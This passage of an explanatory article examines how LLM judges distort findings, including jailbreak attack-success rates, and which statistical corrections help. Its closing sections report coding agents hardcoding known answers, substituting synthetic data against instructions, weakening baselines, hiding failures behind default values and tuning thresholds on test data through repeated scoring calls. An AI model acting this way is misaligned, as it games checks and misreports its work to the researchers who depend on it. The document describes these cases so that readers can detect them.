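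Labelling errors distort comparisons most when studies take different numbers of samples per request. If one team samples each request once, another samples it 100 times, and no answer in either study is harmful, a judge with a specificity of 0.99 will lead the first team to report that about 1% of requests succeeded, while the second may report up to 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published claims about which AI system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements with low validity.

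### Testing 2,361 hypotheses with human and model labels

The largest study of how often such errors change a conclusion comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that other researchers had already labelled. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. The team collected 13 million labels from 18 models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, using five to seven prompts per task.

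They then wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with these labels. Each was about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They formed about half of the groupings from information that came with the data, such as the party or the author's sex, and the rest from keywords. They tested every hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, which took 1.4 million regressions. If only one of the two tests found a significant difference, or if they found significant differences in opposite directions, the team counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong.

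"LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. In LLM hacking, the choices affect the data itself, and even a careful researcher can do it by accident.

| Error | What it means | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
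|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Only the model's labels show a difference | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Type II | Only the human labels show a difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Type S | Both show a difference, but in opposite directions | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2 | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The best models all had an overall risk of about 31%. The Type I rate applies to hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, and the other two rates apply to hypotheses for which they showed one. The overall risk gives these two groups equal weight, so it is not simply the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that led to a wrong conclusion.

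The Type I rate matters more in a field where most tested ideas are false. Suppose only one in ten of the differences that researchers test for is real. With GPT-4o's error rates, about four in five of their significant results would be wrong. If the labels were correct, with the usual 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a little over one in three would be wrong.

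The random-label column helps explain the false positives. A judge that labels at random makes the same errors in both groups, so it hides nearly every real difference but rarely creates a false one. GPT-4o created false differences more than three times as often, although its labels were far more accurate. The most likely explanation is that its errors depended on the text and so were more common in one group than in the other. Baumann and colleagues also flipped human labels at random until they were only as accurate as a model's. For several tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than the flipped ones.

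Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 41% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the size estimated from human labels.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

A p-value near the significance threshold is the most useful warning sign. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive in up to about 70% of cases. Researchers without human labels cannot calculate that p-value, but error rates also peaked when the p-value from the model's labels was near 0.05. Error rates remained substantial further from the threshold, so even a very small p-value did not rule out an error.

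The paper's text calls closeness to the threshold the strongest predictor, but its own analysis ranks it third.

| Predictor | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the human labels showed a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The labelling task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Accuracy of the labels | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt included examples | 0.1% |
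| Whether the prompt was detailed or short | 0.01% |

The remaining 2% or so comes from combinations of accuracy with task and model. All the predictors together explain only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, and a researcher who has only the model's labels cannot use the strongest one.

Prompt wording has little effect in this table once the accuracy of the labels is taken into account. Examples and detailed instructions therefore offer little protection beyond the accuracy they add. A conclusion may still change with the prompt, because the prompt can affect accuracy. For a given model, accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points on average between the best and worst prompts.

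For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98.1% of those with a real difference, at least one combination hid it, and for 68.3% at least one reversed it. As with repeated sampling, a researcher who keeps trying will probably find whatever result they want, because there are about 90 or more combinations and each is wrong perhaps a quarter of the time. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the figures for false and hidden differences to about 70% and 68%.

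More accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not guarantee a correct one. On one task the labels scored 96% on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, yet 16% of the conclusions were wrong. On another task, F1 was 93% and the risk was 50%. The risk was as low as 5% for detecting humour, and above 65% for some models on tasks such as identifying political ideology. Agreement among human labellers did not predict the risk.

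There are two main reasons for caution about the 31%. First, Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, but a conclusion from human labels can itself be a product of chance. Second, if human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and a model's labels give 0.051, they counted an error even though the two results are almost identical. To see how often this happened, they tested whether the difference measured with human labels differed significantly from the one measured with model labels. It did in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, and in 21% to 28% of the correct ones. More than a third of the wrong conclusions may therefore reflect small disagreements near the threshold. In a separate check that allowed for chance in the human results, the overall risk stayed roughly the same, but false positives became more common and missed differences less common.

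The other reason is that the models are old. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the best current judges make far fewer mistakes on many tasks. Larger models had lower risk in this study, though with diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduced Llama's risk by about 14 percentage points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion reduced it by 5. A current model would probably do better than 31%, but how much better is unknown.

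### Harmfulness judges and attack success rates

AI developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers test this training by trying to get around it. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. A judge normally decides which answers are harmful. All the problems above can affect this measure, because harmful answers can be rare, different attacks and chatbots produce different kinds of text, and researchers often count a success if the judge flags any one of many answers.

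In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and colleagues checked four judges built to detect harmful content against 6,642 human labels. The labelled answers came from four chatbots, which were attacked with five methods on 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 and above as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers for the rest. When they checked 90 of the outside labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

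The judges' accuracy averaged 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On requests without any attack, the HarmBench judge correctly labelled 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, so agreement among them did not guarantee accuracy.

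The paper concludes that judges in this kind of research perform close to chance, but its design doesn't support such a general claim. People labelled only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The team did this to save money, since most attacks fail and produce obvious refusals, but it removed the easy cases and left many that had already misled one judge. A judge that is right about 99% of 900 plain refusals and 57% of 100 answers that are hard to classify would be about 95% accurate on all 1,000.

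The accuracy test also used only 2,746 of the labelled answers, chosen so that half were harmful and half harmless for every combination of chatbot and attack. This is a fair way to test whether a judge can tell the two apart, but the mix in ordinary use is different. The near-chance figure therefore applies to an even mix of harmful and harmless answers that were difficult to judge, and is a poor guide to how often a judge is wrong across a whole experiment.

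An accuracy of 57% is still a serious problem for those difficult answers. When half the items are positive, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 57% means they add up to 1.14. By the formula for comparisons, a true difference of 10 percentage points among these answers would appear as only 1.4 points. These answers determine the attack success rate, because a clear refusal rarely counts as a success.

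The paper probably swapped two percentages when describing its data. It gives the shares as "harmful (1437, 78%) and harmless (5205, 22%)", but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and 5,205 is 78%. The paper also notes that there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which fits the counts. Neither version fits its description of the set as "relatively balanced". If the counts are right, people judged that nearly four in five of the answers flagged by StrongREJECT were harmless, which is much worse than the printed 22% suggests.

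To estimate how much published success rates are overstated, Schwinn's team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest success rate to last place. That attack generates up to 10,000 answers per request, so it has the most chances for false positives.

But multiplying by precision can only lower a rate, because it removes false alarms without adding back the harmful answers that the judge missed. In the earlier table of 100 answers, the judge flagged 16 with a precision of 50%. Multiplying 16% by 0.5 gives 8%, but the true rate was 10%, because the judge had labelled two deceptive answers honest. In this study, nobody could measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because people never saw the answers it had passed.

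The correction can also be too severe when the judge flags several answers to the same request. Precision is the chance that a single flagged answer is harmful, and the chance that at least one of five flagged answers is harmful is higher. There is good evidence that success rates are overstated, especially for attacks that use many samples, but the corrected rates are only rough estimates.

### Four judges on the same 596 answers

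A smaller study had human labels for both flagged and unflagged answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 answers from the set that HarmBench's makers had created to test their own judge. ("Jailbreak" is a common name for getting around a model's safety training.) The reference label for each answer was the majority verdict of three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained specifically for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose models with a short prompt. The paper gives precision and sensitivity, which it calls recall, and the other columns are calculated from its figures.

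| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of answers reported as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Human majority | | | | 45% |

The same answers could therefore appear in one paper with a harmful share of 53% and in another with 3%. A reader could not have spotted the problem from precision alone, because Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest precision of the four judges but missed 83% of the harmful answers. Multiplying the reported share by precision brings the HarmBench classifier's 53% down to 44%, close to the true 45%, but only changes Qwen 2.5 7B's 8% to 7.9%. Gao recommends reporting the corrected share but acknowledges that it doesn't account for missed harmful answers.

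These figures deserve less weight than those from the larger studies. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and it uses one dataset. The three general-purpose judges are small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so a better prompt might have raised their sensitivity considerably. The study didn't test frontier models, so its results don't apply to them.

The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's 596 answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it agreed with human labellers on only about half of some sets of answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The two studies used different chatbots, attacks and instructions for the human labellers, so the selection of answers may not explain the whole gap. But a researcher who knew only the 90% figure would have had no reason to expect such low agreement on answers that another judge had flagged.

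## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its numbers

A judge's agreement with people can change a lot between datasets, so the team testing the new prompt has to compare the judge's labels with human labels on its own data. The team can also use this comparison to correct the judge's rate and estimate the corrected rate's uncertainty.

### From the labelling rule to the final run

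The team starts by writing down what counts as deceptive, with examples of borderline cases. The definition should settle, for instance, whether a chatbot deceives the user when it repeats a false statement from a document the user supplied. Human raters and the judge should work from the same definition. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of hypothesis refinement, the human raters received the judge's exact prompt and did not see the judge's labels or each other's.

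Next, the team draws a random sample of answers from each condition, and two people label every answer. Before labelling, someone shuffles the answers and removes anything that shows which prompt produced them, because a labeller who hopes the new prompt works may judge its borderline answers leniently. The sample must include answers the judge passed as well as ones it flagged, so that the team can count the problems the judge missed.

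The team can measure the two people's agreement using Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for more than two people. If agreement is low, the team should rewrite the rule and label a fresh sample. It should also decide in advance how to combine two labels into one. *Tiny Moves* counted an error as present only when both raters had flagged it. This reduces false positives but misses more errors. If each rater independently caught 80% of the errors, both would flag only 64% of them.

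The team will probably want to improve the judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes. It should do this on labelled answers that are not in the final sample, then freeze the prompt, model version and settings before the final run. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likens adjusting the prompt on the final sample, even informally, to p-hacking. Doing so makes the judge fit those answers better than the rest, so the team underestimates the judge's errors.

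After the final run, the team calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition. These figures can be very uncertain. If a random sample of 200 answers contains 20 deceptive ones and the judge flags 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

Human labelling is the most time-consuming part of checking a judge. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, estimate that labelling about 5,000 comments on students' code took 200 hours, or a little over two minutes per comment. At that pace, two people who each label the same 200 answers would need about eight hours each, or sixteen hours each for two conditions with 200 answers per condition.

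### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct the results of an imperfect screening test. It reverses the formula for the reported rate, p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ(q1 + q0 − 1) + (1 − q0)

Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by q1 + q0 − 1 gives the true rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

For the judge that reported 27% deception with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, this is 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%.

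Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for LLM judges. The three numbers in it are all estimates, so the variance has three terms:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q1 + q0 − 1)²

In this formula, n is the number of judged answers, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of truly deceptive and truly honest answers in the calibration set. Each term is the sampling variance of one measured share, multiplied by the square of how strongly that share affects the estimate. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

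Suppose the judge has labelled 1,000 answers and the calibration set contains 100 deceptive and 100 honest ones. The three terms are 0.000197, 0.001296 and 0.000009. Dividing their sum by 0.49 gives 0.0031, whose square root is 0.055. The interval is therefore 10% plus or minus 11 points, or 0% to 21%, since a rate cannot be negative. (An adjustment that Lee's team recommends for small samples changes this to 0% to 20%.)

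Specificity accounts for 86% of that uncertainty, so more labels on honest answers would help, but having the judge label more answers would barely help. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between honest and deceptive answers, based on a small pilot sample. Here it assigns 159 labels to honest answers and 41 to deceptive ones, which narrows the interval to about 1% to 19%.

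Deceptive answers are harder to find. If one answer in ten is deceptive, people have to read about 1,000 random answers to find 100 deceptive ones, which is already enough to estimate the deception rate without the judge. A team can instead take its calibration answers from an older dataset, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets of answers.

When that condition holds, the method works as intended. Lee's team took human votes on six chatbots from Chatbot Arena and repeatedly used a random tenth of them to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

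### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's rate and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people have labelled:

θ = p − average of (judge's label − human label)

A label is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. Suppose people label 200 random answers and find 20 deceptive ones. The judge catches 18 of those and wrongly flags 36 of the 180 honest answers, so it flags 54 in total, or 27%. That is 34 too many, an average error of 17 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the judge's 27% gives 10%, the rate people found.

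Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance. With d for the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree, and m for the number of human labels, it is:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

The judge disagrees with people on 38 of the 200 answers, so d is 0.19 and the second term is 0.1611/200. The total is 0.0010, and the interval is about 4% to 16%.

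The 200 human labels alone also give an estimate of 10%. The variance of that estimate is θ(1 − θ)/m, or 0.09/200, so the interval is about 6% to 14%. Using this judge and correcting its output therefore gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. The judge's errors vary more from answer to answer (variance 0.1611) than the human labels do (0.09), so estimating the average error takes more labels than estimating the deception rate directly.

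A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving the judge a weight, λ (lambda):

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight for this judge is about 0.27, which makes the interval very slightly narrower than the one from human labels alone. Adding the judge's 1,000 labels narrows the interval about as much as adding 46 human labels would.

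An accurate judge is far more useful. The last column of this table is for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.97 that labels 10,000 answers, half of them deceptive.

| Method | Human labels | Weak judge, true rate 10% | Accurate judge, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected rate | None | 24.2% to 29.8% | 49.0% to 51.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 deceptive, 100 honest | 0% to 20.9% | 47.3% to 52.7% |
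| PPI | 200 random | 3.8% to 16.2% | 47.4% to 52.6% |
| PPI++ | 200 random | 6.2% to 13.8% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| Human labels alone | 200 random | 5.8% to 14.2% | 43.1% to 56.9% |

With the accurate judge, all three corrections narrow the interval by more than half. PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 1,500 human labels. The uncorrected rate is right in the last column only because this judge's false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out when the true rate is 50%.

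### Calibration labels from other data

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, with two possible labels, no standard method that makes the same assumptions can beat PPI++ with the best weight. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on each kind of item, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. These results assume that people label a random sample of the same data that the judge labels.

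Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because that assumption may fail. Suppose the team applies PPI with the calibration set of 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers. The weak judge misses 10 of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 20 of the honest ones. These errors partly cancel, so the judge overstates the rate of deception in the calibration set by only 5 points. PPI then gives 22%, when the true rate is 10%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, because it corrects using sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common deception is. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of distribution shift by fixing the true rate at 50% and varying the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased among the five methods they compared. Chen and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

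Rogan–Gladen can also fail, because it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets of answers. In the earlier example, the new prompt had no effect on deception but raised the judge's specificity from 0.80 to 0.95, and the judge reported 13.5%. Correcting that figure with the old prompt's specificity gives −9%. The team would round this up to zero and conclude that the new prompt had eliminated deception. Using the new prompt's specificity gives a corrected rate of 10%, the same as before.

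*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure in real data. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. Their uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 3 about 12 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 3 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

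Fiedler recommends reporting q1 + q0 − 1, known as Youden's J, for each model, along with the difference between the two models' values. In the biology test, J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's, a clear warning against sharing error rates between them. But a small difference doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not differ significantly between them, yet the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates still produced a significant accuracy gap.

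Checking J requires human labels from every condition, so reusing an old calibration set saves much less labeling. A team that already has all its answers should therefore label a fresh random sample from each condition and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when the team cannot get new labels and has good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed. If the errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the results for short and long answers separately and then combining them.

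Rogan–Gladen also works with more than two labels. Instead of sensitivity and specificity, it uses a table of how often the judge gives each label for each true label. In Lee's simulation of conference papers, the judge reported about 312 weak accepts when there were 250. Correcting with a calibration set of 200 papers lowered the estimate to about 265. Each extra label adds error rates to estimate, so rare labels may have to be merged.

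### When human labels alone are better

Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the judge can label unlimited answers, the judge helps only when the true rate lies between these limits:

1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the judge helps |
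|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.97 | 3% to 97% |

For a behaviour that occurs in 10% of answers, the judge has to be correct about 93% of the time, both on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't. None of the seven judges that Lee's team tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

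In theory PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, but this holds only for large samples. Chen and colleagues tested it on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per rival. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random tenth of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The paper does not compare these with intervals from human labels alone, but an ordinary 90% interval from the same 41 to 49 votes would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem not to have improved precision.

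Arawjo gives a formula for estimating in advance what a judge is worth under PPI++:

effective number of human labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers including the labelled ones, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In his simulations, using a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, and a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 was not worth using. These thresholds correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. The weak judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.22, just above the lower threshold. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. His free software package for these corrections, evalstats, reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.

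The experiment on the new prompt needs far more than 30 labeled answers. Suppose the true deception rates under the two prompts are 10% and 6%, and people label 200 of the 500 answers the chatbot has given under each prompt.

| Labels for each prompt | 95% margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels | 5.3 points |
| 200 human labels, weak judge on the other 300 answers | 5.0 points |
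| 200 human labels, accurate judge on the other 300 answers | 4.1 points |
| 500 human labels | 3.4 points |
| 200 human labels, accurate judge on 9,800 further answers | 3.0 points |

The first three margins are too large to detect a difference of 4 points. Labelling all 1,000 answers by hand would make the margin small enough, and would take one person about 40 hours at the pace in Jain's study. The accurate judge gives an even smaller margin with fewer than half as many human labels, but only if the team collects thousands more answers.

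### A false finding with a kappa of 0.66

Arawjo used 860 essays by American students learning English to test what can happen when researchers rely on good agreement alone. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between the four topics (p = 0.47).

Six language models from six providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. He then compared the averages with human scores for 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement". But a standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). On a scale from 1 to 5, the models had scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and essays on another 0.06 points too low. With PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p =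 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of essays to label, and the corrected test gave a false positive in 5% of them, which is the expected rate.

Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were so similar, so the example doesn't show how often judges create false findings. But in his simulations of biased judges on rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small systematic error becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives 37% of the time. Arawjo recommends correcting the results however good the agreement looks.

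### Combining several judges

Jain and colleagues tested whether a group of LLM judges can make up for its members' individual errors. Fourteen models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the models' comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of them valid, depending on the model.

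Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Each method estimated what share of a model's comments were valid, and the team measured how far that estimate was from the experts' figure.

| Method | Largest error across the six models |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after repairing unreadable labels | 4.8 points |
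| Veto: invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
| Regression calibrated on five models' human labels | 1.2 points |

The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the judges' labels were missing or unreadable. Labeling every comment valid would have been slightly better, with a maximum error of 13.5 points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's web page about the project, compares the veto's 2.8 points with the majority's 14.8, but the 2.8 comes from the repaired data, so 4.8 is the fairer comparison.

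The veto's advantage is also smaller than it looks. The six true shares are so close together that guessing 91% for every model would be off by at most 4.5 points. Choosing four as the number of objections required human labels, and the veto still caught only 31% of the invalid comments.

A veto, where one objection is enough to flag an answer, suits judges that miss rare faults, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose three judges each have a specificity of 0.80 and make independent errors. A veto will wrongly flag 49% of the honest answers, compared with 10% for a majority vote. Real judges gain less from voting because they share many errors, as the six that scored the essays did.

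The regression gave the best result. It starts from the same formula as Rogan–Gladen and treats each model's share of valid comments and each judge's sensitivity and specificity as unknowns. It fits these 42 unknowns to the 196 rates that the 14 judges gave the 14 models and to the human labels. The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model. This worked for the comments on student code, but the assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test.

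### When competent people disagree

Some answers have no single right label. Suppose a chatbot writes "I checked the figures" after reading but not recalculating them. One careful labeller may call this deceptive and another may not, even though both understand the rule.

Suppose two people label 200 answers. Both call 12 of them deceptive, the first person alone flags another 10, and the second alone flags another 14. They agree on 88% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.43. The deception rate is 11% by the first person's labels and 13% by the second's. It is 6% if both must flag an answer and 18% if one is enough. A single corrected rate with a narrow interval would not show this range.

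Merging the labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings of each item into one "gold" label and pick the judge that agrees with these labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that a judge chosen this way can perform as much as 34% worse than one chosen by the paper's alternative methods.

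Lee and colleagues suggest that, for such items, researchers may need to estimate a distribution of human judgments instead of one true rate. PPI can estimate a simple version of this, the average share of labellers who would call an answer deceptive. Each human label then becomes 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average in the example is 12%. Arawjo thinks averaging raters should work in principle but leaves a formal method to future work. Rogan–Gladen cannot use fractional labels because it requires every answer to be either deceptive or honest.

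The team can also report the result under each rule. If the new prompt lowers the deception rate both when one labeller's flag is enough and when both must agree, the finding doesn't depend on how the team resolves disputed answers. If the rate falls under only one rule, the team can claim an improvement only for that definition of deception. Arawjo advises against using a judge when people's agreement would fall below about 0.61. Labelling everything by hand removes the judge's errors but not the disagreement between people.

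### What a paper should state about its judge

Both Fiedler and Arawjo provide reporting checklists. Together with the problems described above, they suggest that a paper should give:

- the judge's exact model version, full prompt and settings
- the labelling rule, who the human labellers were, and whether they could see the condition or the judge's labels
- how the team chose the answers for human labelling, and how many it chose from each condition
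- how well the labellers agreed, and how the team turned their labels into one
- whether anyone adjusted the judge's prompt using the answers on which the team then tested it
- for each condition, the counts of correct labels, misses and false alarms, with intervals for sensitivity and specificity
- how many of the judge's labels were missing or unreadable, and how the team counted them
- the uncorrected rate, the corrected rate, the correction method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels

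## When the experiment that ran is not the one described

A team can label every answer correctly and still publish a false result if the code ran a different experiment from the one in the write-up. In the deception experiment, for example, the script used the old prompt for both halves. This is a silent error, in which a program runs to the end but produces a wrong number.

Silent errors, where a program runs but gives a wrong result, are common even in short tasks. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to obtain figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Depending on the set-up, between 21% and 65% of the programs that ran returned a wrong figure. In one set-up, an agent whose program crashed received the error message and could try again, which happened in 20 of 90 runs. All 20 repaired programs ran, but six returned a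 wrong figure, which is harder to notice than a crash.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of this kind in AutoResearchEval, its collection of 800 research runs by agents. An agent was measuring the error of a weather model on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. Its code crashed because two arrays had different shapes. The agent corrected the numerator of the formula but still divided by 121 instead of 240. Every error came out at 1.41 times its correct value, and the agent reported 37.9 metres when the correct figure was about 26.9. Because the bug affected all the models equally, their ranking stayed the same and the results looked plausible.

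### Six substitutions and the traces they leave

An agent may train a model on less data, or for less time, than the plan requires. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that was supposed to test PEGASUS, a model that summarises text. The trained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch on 50,000 examples for three epochs (passes through the data). It scored 55% below a rival summariser, which reversed the original paper's ranking. The configuration file and training log normally record the number of examples and epochs, so a researcher can compare them with the plan. A run that finishes much earlier than expected also suggests that the agent cut the training short.

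An agent may run an experiment on synthetic data, which a program generates, instead of real data. In one AutoResearchEval run, an agent studied which blood measures best predict heart disease, but it created the patient data with a random-number generator. The agent had written the rules linking the measures to the disease, so those rules determined which measures predicted it best. A reviewer can spot this substitution in the code, which calls a random-number function where it should load a file. *On ML Experiments*, an undated account of using Claude Code to replicate papers, reports that Claude Code kept using synthetic data in the full run even though the author had said it was only for trial runs.

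When a component fails or takes too long, an agent may replace it with a lookup table or the known answer. One AutoResearchEval task was to learn the behaviour of a simulated weather system from noisy observations, but the agent wrote the system's true equations into its program. It estimated the one unknown constant from the data as 8.004, but the program replaced any estimate close to 8 with exactly 8. The prediction error was zero, compared with 0.21 for the best published method. An impossibly good score is often the first sign of such a substitution, and the code will contain constants that should have come from training. *On ML Experiments* describes a similar case in which Claude Code had to create search queries for films. It wrote queries that contained the film's title, and accuracy rose above 99%.

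A new method can also look good because the agent has weakened the baseline, the method it is compared with. In one forecasting task, an agent reported an average error of 6% for a simple model and 49% for a neural network. It had given only the simple model recent values of the quantity being forecast. The agent's own analysis then found that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input. A researcher can detect this problem by comparing the two models' input lists or checking the baseline's score against published ones.

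An error handler is code that runs when another step fails. If it fills in a default value, the failure is recorded as data, as when blanks counted as honest answers in the deception experiment. If a handler labels 100 of 500 answers "honest" because the judge failed to respond, a true deception rate of 10% will appear as about 8%, even if the judge labels the rest correctly. Yu and colleagues describe a system that was meant to look up documents before answering questions. When the look-up failed, the model answered from memory and was right 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the look-up worked. A reader could learn little about the method from a single score covering both kinds of answer. The paper's main text gives a different account of this run, in which the agent replaced the answer-writing model with a simple text match. Searching Python code for `except` will find most error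 handlers of this kind, which often leave many identical values in the results.

Finally, test data can leak into training, and a model that has already seen the test items may get a high score by remembering them. In the simplest case, the same item appears in both the training file and the test file, which a search for duplicates will find. Test data can also leak through settings that are chosen by their test scores. One AutoResearchEval agent trained detectors for network attacks properly, but then called the scoring service 128 times to find the alarm thresholds with the highest test accuracy, and the submission log recorded every call.

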